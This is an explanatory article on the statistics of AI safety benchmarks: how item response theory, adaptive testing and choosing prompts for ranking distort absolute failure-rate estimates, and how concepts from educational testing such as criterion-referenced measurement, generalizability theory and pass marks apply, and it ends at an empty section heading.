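# Ranking Models and Estimating Absolute Risk in AI Safety Evaluations

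## What ranking models and estimating a harm rate mean

An AI safety evaluation tests a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, by sending it prompts and counting the harmful responses. Developers run these tests before they release a model, and academic groups publish them as benchmarks so that the same test can be run on many models. Readers, including regulators and business customers, use the scores, usually percentages, to compare models and to judge how much harm one model will do once people are using it.

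Suppose a company is choosing between two models, A and B, for its website's chatbot. Its managers want to know which model is safer and how many harmful responses to expect from each in a month. They find a published test of 500 prompts on which A responded harmfully to 20 percent and B to 30 percent. The test is decent evidence that A is safer, since both models faced the same prompts and the gap is too wide to be luck. It is almost useless for estimating the monthly number of harmful responses. If the site handles two million requests a month, a 20 percent rate would mean 400,000 harmful responses from A. That estimate would hold only if customers sent the same kinds of prompts as the testers, in the same proportions, whereas most customers ask routine questions such as where their parcel is.

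### Items, pools and three different rates

An *item* is one test prompt and the rule for scoring the response as safe or harmful. The rule is part of the item because a response can pass under one rule and fail under another. The *judge* applies the rule and can be a person, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or a second language model. A *pool* is the full set of items from which testers select a shorter test.

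A *failure rate* is the share of responses that the judge scores as harmful on a stated set of items, and it means little without that set. The *deployment rate* is the share of all responses in real use that are harmful. Because use differs between products, a deployment rate needs a *target distribution*, meaning the requests it covers and how often each occurs. For the company with the website, that might be everything customers type into the chat window in an ordinary month. A children's homework app would have a different target distribution, so the same model could have a very different deployment rate there.

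If the requests fall into kinds, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the deployment rate is a weighted average:

deployment rate = q₁h₁ + q₂h₂ + q₃h₃ + …

Here q is the share of requests of a given kind, and h is the probability that the model responds harmfully to a request of that kind. Each q is a *prevalence*, meaning how often a kind of request or behaviour occurs in a stated body of traffic. The managers can get their count by multiplying the deployment rate by the number of responses in a month. A safety test provides evidence about the h's, but the q's have to come from traffic records or a guess about the traffic.

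So a percentage attached to a model's safety can be any of three quantities, and readers often confuse them.

| Quantity | Which requests it covers | How much each request counts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on a selected subset | Items that someone picked from the pool | Usually all the same |
| Failure rate on the whole pool | Every item that the test's makers wrote or collected | Usually all the same |
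| Deployment rate | What users send | In proportion to how often users send it |

The failure rate on a randomly drawn subset estimates the pool's failure rate, within sampling error. If testers choose the items some other way, the two rates can differ by more than that. One example is a *hard-prompt set*, a test set made up of prompts that models have failed or that testers expect them to fail. Testers still have the whole pool, so they can correct for the difference by running the rest of it or by estimating the missing responses with a statistical model.

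Estimating a harm rate in deployment from results on the pool requires information about how often people make each kind of request, which further testing on the pool can't provide. The makers of a pool typically try to cover many kinds of harm, so they may include as many prompts about nerve agents as about insulting a colleague, although people surely ask for insults far more often.

### The two-parameter logistic model

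Recent attempts to shorten safety tests lean on *item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that predict a response from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. IRT grew up in educational testing. The version that matters most here goes back to the American test theorist Frederic Lord in 1952, according to van der Linden, in *Unidimensional Logistic Response Models*, though Lord worked with the cumulative normal curve. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out the logistic version, which has almost the same S shape and easier mathematics. Two recent papers carry it over to AI safety: Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, and Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Both treat language models as the test-takers and a safe response as the right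 answer. The formula is

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The parameter θ (theta) is the model's *ability*, its position on the scale that IRT fits. In safety testing, ability usually means the model's tendency to respond safely, not how capable it is. A weak model that refuses everything would have a very high ability on a test made up of harmful requests.

The parameter b is the item's *difficulty*, the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely. A prompt with a high b draws harmful responses even from fairly safe models. The parameter a is the item's *discrimination*, or how sharply the item separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. On a graph of P(safe) against ability, the slope at the midpoint is a/4, so a higher a makes the curve steeper (Baker, 2001, *The Basics of Item Response Theory*).

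Some numbers help. Give an item a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2. A model with ability 0.5 then has a 27 percent chance of responding safely, and a model with ability 1.5 has a 73 percent chance. Cut the discrimination to 0.5 and the chances become 44 and 56 percent, so the item barely tells the two models apart. A simpler relative, the Rasch model, fixes a at 1 for every item. Spagliardi and colleagues prefer the two-parameter version because safety prompts differ a good deal in how sharply they separate models. (Anyone comparing a-values across sources should know that Birnbaum usually multiplies a by an extra constant of 1.7, to match the normal curve. The recent safety papers leave it out.)

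*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) calls the two phases of the work calibration and scoring. In calibration, many models respond to the items, and a computer fits the a's and b's to the whole grid of safe and harmful responses. In scoring, a new model responds to some of the items, and the tester estimates that model's θ, treating the a's and b's as known.

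The θ scale is partly a convention. Baker sets its midpoint at zero and its unit at one. A model with θ = 2 isn't twice as safe as one with θ = 1, and neither number is a percentage.

### Item information

Why would a tester choose one prompt over another? Suppose two models lie a small distance d apart in ability. Their chances of responding safely to a given item then differ by about aP(1 − P)d, because aP(1 − P) is the slope of the curve at that point. Against this small difference stands the noise in any single response, which has a standard deviation of √(P(1 − P)). Divide the difference by the noise, square the result and set d aside, and what remains is

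I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

This is the item's *information* at ability θ. Birnbaum defines information for a whole test the same way, from the slope of the expected score and the spread of scores around it, and uses it as an index of precision. If responses are independent once ability is fixed, the items' information adds up. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total, so quadrupling the information roughly halves the error.

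The factor P(1 − P) is largest when P is one half, and shrinks towards zero as a safe response becomes nearly certain or nearly impossible. Here are five invented items as they would work on a model with ability 0:

| Item | a | b | P(safe) | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline and sharp | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fairly hard | 1.5 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Borderline but blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
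| Very easy | 2 | −3 | 0.998 | 0.01 |
| Very hard | 2 | 3 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

One response to the sharp borderline item gives about as much information about this model's position on the scale as a hundred responses to items like the very easy one. A tester who can run only 50 prompts and wants to separate models of roughly this ability will fill the test with items like the first and skip the last two kinds. If the models range widely in safety, the tester needs items that are informative at several points along the scale. The formula does not account for how often people send such prompts in real life.

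### The steps of an adaptive test

A fixed short test gives every model the same items. An *adaptive test* chooses each next item from the model's earlier responses. The idea is older than computers: de Ayala, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing*, traces it to the Binet–Simon intelligence test of the early 1900s, in which the examiner moved a child up to harder questions after a success. With a calibrated pool, the modern procedure goes like this:

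1. Estimate the model's ability. Before the first response the tester has to guess, and the usual guess is the average, θ = 0.
2. Choose the most informative remaining item at that estimate.
3. Send the prompt and have the judge score the response as safe or harmful.
4. Update the estimate, upwards after a safe response and downwards after a harmful one.
5. Stop if the test has reached its set length, or if the standard error has fallen below a chosen limit. Otherwise go back to step 2.

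The tester starts by assuming that abilities follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and chooses the sharp borderline item first from the five invented ones. If the model responds safely, its estimated ability rises from 0 to about 0.52. The fairly hard item is the most informative of the remaining four at that ability, so the tester gives it next. If the model responds harmfully to that item, the estimate falls to about 0.31. The bell-curve assumption matters most for very safe models, because without it the best-fitting ability for a model that has responded safely to every item so far would be infinite.

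De Ayala writes that the procedure generally selects items on which the test-taker has about a 50 percent chance of success. If the pool has items of suitable difficulty, a very safe model and a rather unsafe one will both fail about half their prompts, because the safer model gets much harder ones. Their raw failure rates then can't be used even to rank them. Truong and colleagues describe the same problem in security testing, where evaluators often adapt the attacks to the model, so the average success rate reflects both the model's weakness and the difficulty of the attacks. Models have to be compared by their θ estimates, which take difficulty into account.

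### What each question requires

Ranking models requires only their order. Under the two-parameter model, if every a is above zero, a model with higher ability is more likely to respond safely on each item. The expected order is therefore the same on easy prompts, hard prompts and any mixture of them, so a tester who only wants the order can choose items freely. Stretching or squeezing the θ scale also leaves the ranking unchanged, as long as the models stay in the same order.

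Models can be ranked without a target distribution only if one number is enough to describe each model's safety. Suppose model A is better than model B at refusing requests about weapons but worse at handling users who talk about self-harm. Which model is safer overall then depends on how common each kind of conversation is, so even the ranking needs a target distribution.

Educational testers make a related distinction between norm-referenced tests, which compare a student with other students, and criterion-referenced tests, which report what the student has mastered. A rate always requires a stated set of items, so item response theory (IRT) can turn an ability into a percentage only for such a set. Baker works through a four-item test on which a test-taker of ability 1.0 has success probabilities of 0.73, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.62, or 2.61 expected successes out of four. If this were a safety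 test, the expected failure rate would be about 35 percent. If each item were two units more difficult, the same test-taker's expected failure rate would be 72 percent. Truong and colleagues suggest interpreting ability as the expected share of correct responses over all questions in the target domain. That is a reasonable shorthand once the domain and the weight of each question are specified, but the ability estimate, θ, includes neither.

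Ranking models and estimating a harm rate conflict most clearly over prompts that every model handles safely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues remove items on which all the models had the same result, because those items don't help distinguish the models. This is right for ranking, but it can make an estimated harm rate badly wrong, because most real requests may resemble the removed items, and every safe response to them belongs in the denominator.

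## How selecting prompts changes a failure rate: a worked example

Imagine a pool of 1,000 prompts, all of them requests that could draw a harmful response. Most are easy, and any model fails them about one time in a thousand. Twenty are so hard that every model nearly always fails. The other 80 separate the models. Call two of the models A and B again, with new invented numbers:

| Kind of prompt | Number | A fails | B fails | Expected failures, A | Expected failures, B |
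|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 900 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Discriminating | 80 | 10% | 40% | 8 | 32 |
| Very hard | 20 | 90% | 90% | 18 | 18 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 2.69% | 5.09% | 26.9 | 50.9 |

On the whole pool, B fails about 1.9 times as often as A. To shorten the test, a tester then keeps only the 80 discriminating prompts. A fails 10 percent of them and B fails 40 percent. A is still the safer model, but selection has multiplied its failure rate by 3.7 and B's by 7.9, so B fails four times as often as A on the selected prompts.

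The tester's 80 prompts are a good choice for ranking the models, because the whole expected gap of 24 failures comes from them and the other 920 contribute only noise. The short test even separates the models slightly better than the full pool does, with a gap of 4.7 standard errors against 4.3. If the tester had drawn 80 prompts at random, only six or seven would have been discriminating, and A would have failed about two prompts to B's four. A gap that small could easily disappear by chance. But over many such draws, the failure rates would average 2.69 percent for A and 5.09 percent for B, which are the correct rates for the pool.

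Real benchmarks behave in much the same way. In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked 100-question subsets from tests of knowledge and reasoning, favouring questions where success rises sharply from weaker to stronger models. The score gaps between neighbouring models were 2.9 times as wide on the subset as on the full benchmark for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and about six times as wide for PopQA, which asks short factual questions. For A and B, the gap grows from 2.4 points to 30, or 12.5 times. All six models kept their order on both benchmarks, and random subsets left the gaps about the same. Hu and colleagues count wider gaps as a success, and for ranking they are, but anyone who read the PopQA subset scores as accuracy on the full benchmark would think the models much further apart than they are.

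### The general formula

A little algebra gives the size of the distortion. For each prompt in the pool, let p be the probability that the model fails it and s the probability that the tester includes it in the shorter test. In the example, s is 1 for the 80 discriminating prompts and 0 for the rest. If the tester instead chose prompts at random, with some more likely to be chosen than others, s could lie between 0 and 1.

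The expected length of the shorter test is the sum of all the s's. The expected number of failures on it is the sum of the products s × p. Dividing failures by length, and writing both as averages over the pool, gives

expected subset rate = mean(sp) / mean(s)

The covariance of s and p, which measures whether they tend to be high on the same prompts, is mean(sp) − mean(s) × mean(p). Since mean(p) is the pool rate, the first formula becomes

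expected subset rate = pool rate + Cov(s, p) / mean(s)

This is exact if the tester fixes the length of the test in advance, and a close approximation for long tests if not.

For model A, mean(s) is 80/1,000, or 0.08, and mean(sp) is 80 × 0.1/1,000, or 0.008. The covariance is 0.008 − 0.08 × 0.0269, or about 0.00585. Dividing by 0.08 gives 0.0731, so selection adds 7.31 percentage points to the pool rate of 2.69 percent, which gives the 10 percent failure rate on the selected prompts. For model B, it adds 34.91 points.

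Survey statisticians have long used this result. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, applies it to surveys that anyone can join, with s as each person's chance of taking part. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, traces it to work by Hartley and Ross in 1954 and stresses that it needs no assumptions about how the data came about. Meng also splits the error into three factors: the correlation between selection and the quantity of interest, a term that depends on the share of the population selected, and the spread of that quantity. The correlation between selection and failure is 0.17 for A and 0.63 for B. The same selection inflates B's rate much more because nearly two thirds of B's expected failures are on the prompts the tester kept, while two thirds of A's are on the very hard prompts, which the tester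 dropped.

Random selection makes the covariance zero, but a bigger test doesn't help if the tester keeps selecting prompts the same way. With a pool of a million prompts in the same proportions, the 80,000 discriminating ones would still give A a rate of 10 percent. The margin of error would be about 0.2 points, so the wrong rate would look precise. Meng calculates that a correlation of only about −0.005 between reporting a voting preference and supporting Donald Trump in 2016 would make a sample of 2.3 million voters no more accurate than a random sample of about 400.

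Truong and colleagues tested this on AI benchmarks. From each dataset they drew 50 easy subsets and 50 hard ones, with 100 questions in each, and scored a model they had left out of the calibration. Its average score on a subset was often far from its score on the full dataset. The ability estimates were much more stable, which is why a fitted IRT model can often predict the score on the full pool from selected items. Testers can also correct a rate by weighting the responses, but only if every prompt had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. That correction doesn't work in the example, because 920 prompts had no chance of being selected.

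The formula also assumes that the tester chooses the prompts before seeing the responses that count towards the score. Suppose instead that the tester runs both models once on the whole pool and keeps only the prompts on which A responded safely and B harmfully. There would be about 31 or 32 of these. Because of this selection, A's failure rate on those responses is 0 percent and B's is 100 percent. If the tester ran the same prompts again, A would fail on about 14 percent of them and B on about 42 percent.

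A milder version of this affects adaptive tests. *Item response theory, computer adaptive testing and the risk of self-deception* (Benton, 2021) describes how these tests tend to pick items whose discrimination was overestimated in calibration, because calibration samples are often only a few hundred students. Calibration samples of language models are usually smaller. For example, Spagliardi and colleagues had between 29 and 82 models for each benchmark.

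### When selection lowers the rate

In the main example, selection raises both rates because the tester discards many prompts that the models nearly always pass. Selection can also lower both rates. Suppose a second pool has 100 prompts. On 80 of them, A fails 5 percent of the time and B fails 10 percent, and on the other 20 every model always fails. The pool rates are 24 percent for A and 28 percent for B. The 20 impossible prompts don't help rank the models, so a tester drops them, and the rates fall to 5 and 10 percent. For A, the covariance is −0.152. Dividing it by the mean selection probability of 0.8 gives −0.19, which is the 19-point drop from A's pool rate.

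If the 20 prompts ask for help with a serious crime, and every current model gives it, they are probably the most important prompts in the pool. A tester who only wanted a ranking would be right to remove them, but a company that read the resulting 5 percent as A's failure rate would not know about them.

Testers often remove such prompts as routine cleaning, before any deliberate selection. Spagliardi and colleagues discard items whose responses have a variance of 0.01 or less across models. With 82 models or fewer, that removes only the items on which every model had the same result. If 80 earlier models had each failed the easy prompts in the first pool at a rate of one in a thousand, each easy prompt would have a 92 percent chance of showing no failures. The rule would then remove about 830 of the 900 easy prompts and keep nearly all of the discriminating and very hard ones. This cleaning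 alone would raise A's failure rate to about 15 percent and B's to about 30 percent.

### A new model that fails differently

So far, every selection has preserved the ranking. A third model, C, behaves like A on the discriminating and very hard prompts but fails 5 percent of the easy ones, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on well-known tricks and neglected plainly worded requests.

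| Model | Failure rate on easy prompts | Failure rate on the whole pool | Failure rate on the 80 selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 2.69% | 10% |
| B | 0.1% | 5.09% | 40% |
| C | 5% | 7.10% | 10% |

C is the worst of the three on the pool, with 45 expected failures on easy prompts alone. On the selected test, it ties with A and looks four times as safe as B. The tester chose prompts that separated A from B and had no reason to expect easy prompts to separate any models.

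C does better than B on some prompts and worse on others, which the two-parameter model rules out because it puts any two models in the same order on every item. A tester who runs only the 80 selected prompts will see nothing odd about C. Adding 60 easy prompts, drawn at random, would take little extra work and give a 95 percent chance of seeing C fail at least once, compared with 6 percent for A or B.

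Hu and colleagues have some evidence on how often selecting prompts changes the order of real models, as it does with C. They repeated their selection using other models' responses and tested the resulting subsets on the original six models. On most benchmarks the subsets largely preserved the order, but on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the rank agreement fell to between 0.72 and 0.75, where 1 means the same order. With six models, that means roughly two of the fifteen pairs were in the wrong order. The gaps between neighbouring models were still wider than on the full benchmark, so a wide gap doesn't guarantee that the order is right.

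*How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of predicting a model's full benchmark score from at most 50 items, across 19 benchmarks. When the new models came from the same mix as the old ones, the best method was simply to draw items at random and use the old models' results to learn how scores on those items relate to full scores. This cut the average error by 37 percent compared with just averaging the random sample. When the new models were all better than the old ones, most methods did no better than the plain average, though one correction method kept a modest advantage. The predictions worked to the extent that new models succeeded and failed on the same items as old models. The benchmarks mostly tested capability, and I know of no reason to expect safety failures to be more regular.

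### Why adaptive tests push every model towards 50 percent

The factor P(1 − P) in the information formula is 0.25 when the model has a 50 percent chance of responding safely, 0.09 when the chance is 90 percent, and 0.001 when it is 99.9 percent. Among equally sharp prompts, an adaptive test therefore favours those for which this chance is closest to 50 percent. If the pool has enough such prompts for each model, each model fails about half of its test.

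Eggen and Verschoor (2004), in *Optimal Testing With Easy or Difficult Items in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, measured the effect in simulations. In one, 4,000 test-takers of varied ability each took 40 items from a bank of 300. With random items, the scores averaged 50 percent correct, with a standard deviation of 19.9 points. When the test instead chose the most informative items for each person, abler test-takers got harder questions, and the scores averaged 49.7 percent with a standard deviation of only 8.6 points. Forty tosses of a fair coin would give a standard deviation of 7.9 points, so most of the remaining variation in raw scores looks like luck.

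The effect of selection depends on which items are in the bank. When Eggen and Verschoor selected items for a 90 percent chance of success, test-takers got only about 75 percent right, because the bank had too few very easy items. The invented pool similarly has no discriminating prompts that A fails half the time, so an adaptive test would end up giving both models the same 80 prompts, and the raw failure rates would again be 10 and 40 percent.

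Suppose we add 80 harder prompts that A fails half the time. If they distinguish safer models from less safe ones as sharply as the first 80 do, B fails them 86 percent of the time. The tester soon switches A to the new prompts but keeps B on the old ones, where B's chance of failing is closer to 50 percent. A's raw failure rate is then about 50 percent and B's about 40 percent, so A scores worse even though it is the safer model.

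Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Application* recommends adaptive selection for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its failures. The chapter defines an attack success rate as a probability over a stated distribution of harmful prompts. The raw failure rate from an adaptive test doesn't fit that definition because the mix of prompts changes with the model being tested.

### From the pool to deployment

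Even the pool rate differs from a deployment rate. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is a request of the kind in the pool, that real requests of this kind have the pool's mixture of easy, discriminating and very hard prompts, and that the other 999 messages never produce a harmful response. A's deployment rate is then 0.001 × 0.0269, or about 2.7 harmful responses per 100,000 messages, compared with about 5.1 for B and 7.1 for C. On a website with two million messages a month, A would produce roughly 54 harmful responses, B 102 and C 142. Using the rates from the 80 selected prompts instead would give 200, 800 and 200.

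The assumed mixture matters a great deal. If real requests of this kind were 99 percent easy, 0.8 percent discriminating and 0.2 percent very hard, A would produce about 0.4 harmful responses per 100,000 messages, B about 0.6 and C about 5.2. C would produce nearly nine times as many harmful responses as B, even though it failed a quarter as often on the selected test.

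## Educational testing: ranking students and certifying mastery

Educational testers had to choose between ranking people and measuring the level each person had reached decades before AI evaluators did. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2025) explains that much early large-scale testing took place in the military and in industry. It was used to select personnel, so testers cared about differences between individuals. During the Second World War, the American psychologist Robert Glaser tested bomber-crew trainees in this way. He compared each trainee with earlier ones, the "norm group", so one might score at the 98th percentile and another at the 30th. The education researcher James Popham describes Glaser's work in *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014), an article for the educators' association ASCD, and notes that such comparisons made it easy to fill a limited number of places.

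In the late 1950s Glaser took up programmed instruction, in which students work through material in small steps and have to get each step right before moving on. Its designers revised the material until almost everyone learned it, so almost everyone scored near the top and ranking the students became pointless. In a 1963 paper, *Instructional Technology and the Measurement of Learning Outcomes*, Glaser proposed *criterion-referenced* measurement as an alternative to the older *norm-referenced* kind. Criterion-referenced measurement compares a student's performance with a defined body of skill or knowledge rather than with other students' performance.

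Popham's example is a list of 250 hard-to-spell words. A student who gets 90 percent right on a representative sample of the list has probably mastered about 90 percent of it. The same student could be at the 78th percentile, the 98th or the 30th, depending on how well the norm group spells.

The word "criterion" was ambiguous from the start because Glaser used it for both a body of content and a level of performance. Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, quotes Glaser's call to "behaviorally specify minimum levels of performance" and observes that later writers gave different weight to the two ideas. According to Popham, most specialists had settled on the body of content by the end of the 1970s, but he complains that the other meaning has been gradually returning. A safety standard needs both a stated set of requests and a level of performance on them.

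### Choosing items for each purpose

Classical item analysis, which testers used before item response theory (IRT), starts with two numbers for each item. The first is the share of students who answer correctly. The second measures discrimination, for instance as the success rate of the strongest third of students minus that of the weakest third. If 80 percent of the strongest third and 20 percent of the weakest third answer correctly, the difference is 0.60. An item that everyone answers correctly has a difference of zero and adds the same point to every score, so a tester who wants to rank students drops it. Some safety researchers likewise drop prompts that every model handles safely.

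Suppose every student in a class can spell 150 of the 250 words. Item analysis removes those 150, so a student who can spell 225 of the 250 scores 75 percent on the remaining 100 words instead of 90 percent on the full list.

*Domain sampling* avoids this by drawing items at random from the whole body of content. If the teacher tests the same student on 50 random words from the full list, the expected score is 90 percent, with a standard error of about 4 points. The whole class will be able to spell about 30 of those words, so those words don't help rank the students.

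Popham and Theodore Husek argued in a 1969 paper, *Implications of Criterion-Referenced Measurement*, that a criterion-referenced test doesn't need variation in its scores, and that a tester should keep an item everyone passes if it represents an important part of the content. For example, a first-aid examiner wants to know whether each student can recognise that someone has stopped breathing, even if the whole class can. Popham and Husek still advised testers to be suspicious of any item that weak students pass more often than strong ones, because it is probably flawed.

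Woodson, in *The Issue of Item and Test Variance for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, disputed the claim that such items need no variance, because it rests on statistics from a particular sample. An item that nobody passes before a course and everybody passes afterwards has no variance in either group, yet it separates the two groups perfectly. Safety testers likewise have good reason to keep prompts that every model handles the same way. Older models may have answered a prompt that all of this year's models refuse, or a future model may answer it after a change in its training.

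Popham insists that the labels "norm-referenced" and "criterion-referenced" belong to interpretations of scores, since a school can report the same result as a percentile or as a percentage of the content. In *Toward an Integration of Theory and Method for Criterion-Referenced Tests*, Hambleton and Novick (1972) accept that a test built for ranking can be used to certify mastery, and vice versa, but consider neither use "particularly satisfactory". A test built for ranking may cover some objectives with only a few items, or none. Scores on a test built to measure mastery tend to lie close together, which makes students hard to rank.

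They also connect the choice to the decision that follows. Ranking suits "fixed-quota" selection, where the number of places is limited. Certifying mastery is "quota-free", since everyone or no one might pass. A company that needs one chatbot has a quota of one. If it wants to know whether any candidate is safe enough for customers to use, it has no quota, and it should reject even the best candidate if that one falls short.

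### Relative and absolute error

Random sampling removes the bias from a score but leaves chance error, and the amount of error depends on whether the tester wants a ranking or a level. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), is a method for estimating both amounts. It treats the items on a test as a random sample from a much larger set. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, quote Cronbach's recollection that testers began to write generally about sampling items, as well as people, only after Frederic Lord's work in 1955.

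In the simplest design, every person answers the same items. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, breaks one person's score on one item into four parts:

score = overall mean + person effect + item effect + remainder

The person effect is the gap between the person's average over all possible items and the overall mean. The item effect is how much easier or harder the item is than average across people. The remainder includes luck and the fact that some people find a particular item unusually easy. These three effects have variances σ²(p), σ²(i) and σ²(pi). Averaging over n randomly drawn items divides the last two by n.

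Take two students, Ana and Ben. Ana would get 70 percent of all possible items right and Ben 60 percent, and the pass mark is 65. The examiner happens to draw an easy set of items, which raises both scores by 8 points, to 78 and 68. Ana is still ten points ahead, because the 8 points cancel when the examiner subtracts one score from the other. But Ben has passed an exam that he should have failed. The difficulty of the items is therefore a source of error for a level, though not for a ranking:

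relative error variance = σ²(pi)/n

absolute error variance = [σ²(i) + σ²(pi)]/n

Each error has its own reliability coefficient, from 0 to 1. The *generalizability coefficient*, from Cronbach and colleagues, is σ²(p) divided by the sum of σ²(p) and the relative error variance. In 1977, Brennan and Michael Kane added the *dependability coefficient*, which uses the absolute error variance instead.

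The table shows two invented cases. The first is a 40-item exam on which the average student gets 70 percent right. The second is a test of 100 prompts drawn at random from a very large pool, which has the same mixture of easy, discriminating and very hard prompts as the pool in the previous section. In this second case, half of all models behave like A and half like B.

| | Student exam, 40 items | Safety test, 100 prompts |
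|---|---|---|
| σ²(p) | 0.01 | 0.00014 |
| σ²(i) | 0.04 | 0.0197 |
| σ²(pi) | 0.16 | 0.0176 |
| Relative standard error | 6.3 points | 1.3 points |
| Absolute standard error | 7.1 points | 1.9 points |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Dependability coefficient | 0.67 | 0.28 |

On the exam, item difficulty contributes only a fifth of the absolute error variance, so the relative and absolute standard errors are close. On the safety test it contributes more than half, because the pool includes both prompts that almost no model fails and prompts that almost every model fails. With 100 random prompts, the test ranks the models poorly and measures their failure rates even less reliably. With 1,000 prompts, the coefficients rise to 0.89 for ranking and 0.79 for failure rates.

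Item difficulty cancels out of a comparison only if everyone answers the same items. Brennan also describes a design in which each person gets a different sample, so the error in a comparison includes item difficulty. The true difference between the failure rates of models A and B is 2.4 points. If two laboratories each drew their own 100 prompts from this pool, one to test model A and the other to test model B, the standard error of the measured difference would be about 2.7 points, compared with 1.9 if they used the same prompts.

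All these formulas assume the tester draws items at random. If the tester picks prompts because they are hard, a larger n shrinks the standard error but not the selection bias described in the previous section.

The error also depends on how far the tester wants to generalise. In *Generalizability Theory* (1992), an instructional module, Brennan imagines an investigator who gives students three essay prompts and has two raters mark every essay. For conclusions about essay prompts and raters in general, the relative standard error is 0.30 points, the absolute one is 0.35, and the coefficients are 0.74 and 0.68. The 2003 paper uses the same numbers but supposes that the investigator cares only about these three prompts. The coefficients then rise to 0.88 and 0.86 without any new data. Lee and Harris note that reliability in IRT normally refers to hypothetical repetitions of a test with items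 of exactly the same difficulty and discrimination. They therefore expect IRT reliability coefficients to be higher than those from generalizability theory, other things being equal. A safety score may similarly have a narrow margin of error because the analysis treats the prompts as fixed. That margin applies only to performance on those prompts and leaves out the uncertainty from having drawn them rather than others.

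It isn't always fair to demand high coefficients, either. Both coefficients have σ²(p) in the numerator, so if all students know the material equally well, both are zero, however accurately the test measures what they know. Hambleton and Novick credit Ronald Carver with an extreme version of this complaint in 1970, that everyone could get almost the same score on two forms of a test and the usual correlation would still be close to zero. A set of equally safe models would produce the same result. Brennan advises reporting the error variances alongside the coefficients, and the absolute standard error is more useful for someone who needs a failure rate.

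### Setting a pass mark

Examiners often set pass marks with the Angoff method, named after the test specialist William Angoff. Judges imagine a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimate that candidate's chance of answering each item correctly. If the estimates for four items are 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, the pass mark is their sum, 2.6 out of 4, or 65 percent. For four easier items, the same judges might estimate 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, which puts the pass mark at 85 percent. Both pass marks represent the same standard. Similarly, a rule that a model must respond safely to 95 percent of prompts doesn't set a fixed standard unless it specifies the prompts.

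In *Estimating Criterion-Referenced Standards for Multiple-Choice Examinations*, Hughes, Schumacher and Wright found that the Rasch model, the IRT model with equal discrimination for every item, is a workable way to put judgments about different sets of items on one scale. They also found it useful to show judges feedback on their estimates and let them reconsider. Even with both steps, setting a standard requires judgment, and Hambleton and Novick call the choice of a cut-off "primarily a value judgment".

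A second value judgment is how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. In Hambleton and Novick's example, passing a student who hasn't mastered the material is eight times as bad as failing one who has. Suppose that, given the evidence, a student has an 85 percent chance of being above the standard. Passing the student then has an expected loss of 0.15 × 8, or 1.2, and failing the student has an expected loss of 0.85. The examiner should therefore fail the student, even though the student has probably mastered the material. A pass would be justified only if the chance exceeded eight ninths, or about 89 percent.

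Hambleton and Novick would also let the examiner use other students' results. In their example, the pass mark is 65 percent, and students average 40 percent on a short test before a course and 80 percent on one after it. A score of 70 percent before the course probably overstates a student's ability, and a score of 60 percent afterwards probably understates it. The usual correction moves each score towards the group average, and moves it further when the test is less reliable. With a reliability of 0.7, the 70 becomes 61, a fail, and the 60 becomes 66, a pass. Evaluators could similarly use results from a developer's earlier models. This would be risky because a new training method can make a model differ more from its predecessors than a student differs from classmates.

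Brennan and Kane measure the reliability of pass-fail decisions with a version of the dependability coefficient that adds the squared distance between the average score and the pass mark to σ²(p) in both the numerator and the denominator. For the 40-item exam, it is 0.67 with a pass mark of 70 percent, which is the average score, and 0.80 with a pass mark of 60 percent, because fewer students are then close to the pass mark. Hambleton and Novick had already objected to a similar coefficient that Livingston proposed in 1972. In their view, it matters only which side of the pass mark a student is on, not how far away, so they suggest counting how often two parallel tests lead to the same decision.

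### Adaptive tests for pass-fail decisions

Testers can also build an adaptive test around a pass mark. This kind of *classification test* commonly uses items that are informative at the pass mark, rather than at the student's estimated ability, and stops as soon as the pass-or-fail decision is clear.

In a hypothetical body of content, 60 percent of the items are like the very easy one in the earlier table of item information, and 40 percent are like the sharp borderline one. The pass mark is 80 percent of the content. A student with ability 0 has a 99.8 percent chance on each very easy item and a 50 percent chance on each borderline one, an average of almost exactly 80 percent. The pass mark is therefore at ability 0, where the borderline items are far more informative, so the test uses only those. A student exactly at the pass mark gets half of them right, which someone who didn't know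 how the test worked might mistake for failing badly.

Testers can decide when to stop by using the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each response, the tester calculates how much more likely the responses so far would be from a student a little above the pass mark, say at 0.5, than from one a little below it, at −0.5. With these items, each correct response multiplies this ratio by 2.7 and each wrong one divides it by 2.7. Stopping at 19 to 1 in either direction keeps the error rate for students at those two abilities to about 5 percent. The test therefore ends when right answers outnumber wrong ones by three, or the reverse. A student with ability 1 needs about four items on average, and a student exactly at the pass mark needs about nine.

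So a test made up entirely of discriminating items can support an absolute decision, but only if the tester knows where 80 percent of the full content falls on the ability scale. Calculating that point requires the very easy items, which item analysis would have discarded. The IRT model must also hold for the person or system taking the test, and it did not hold for model C in the previous section.

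### A syllabus and a stream of users

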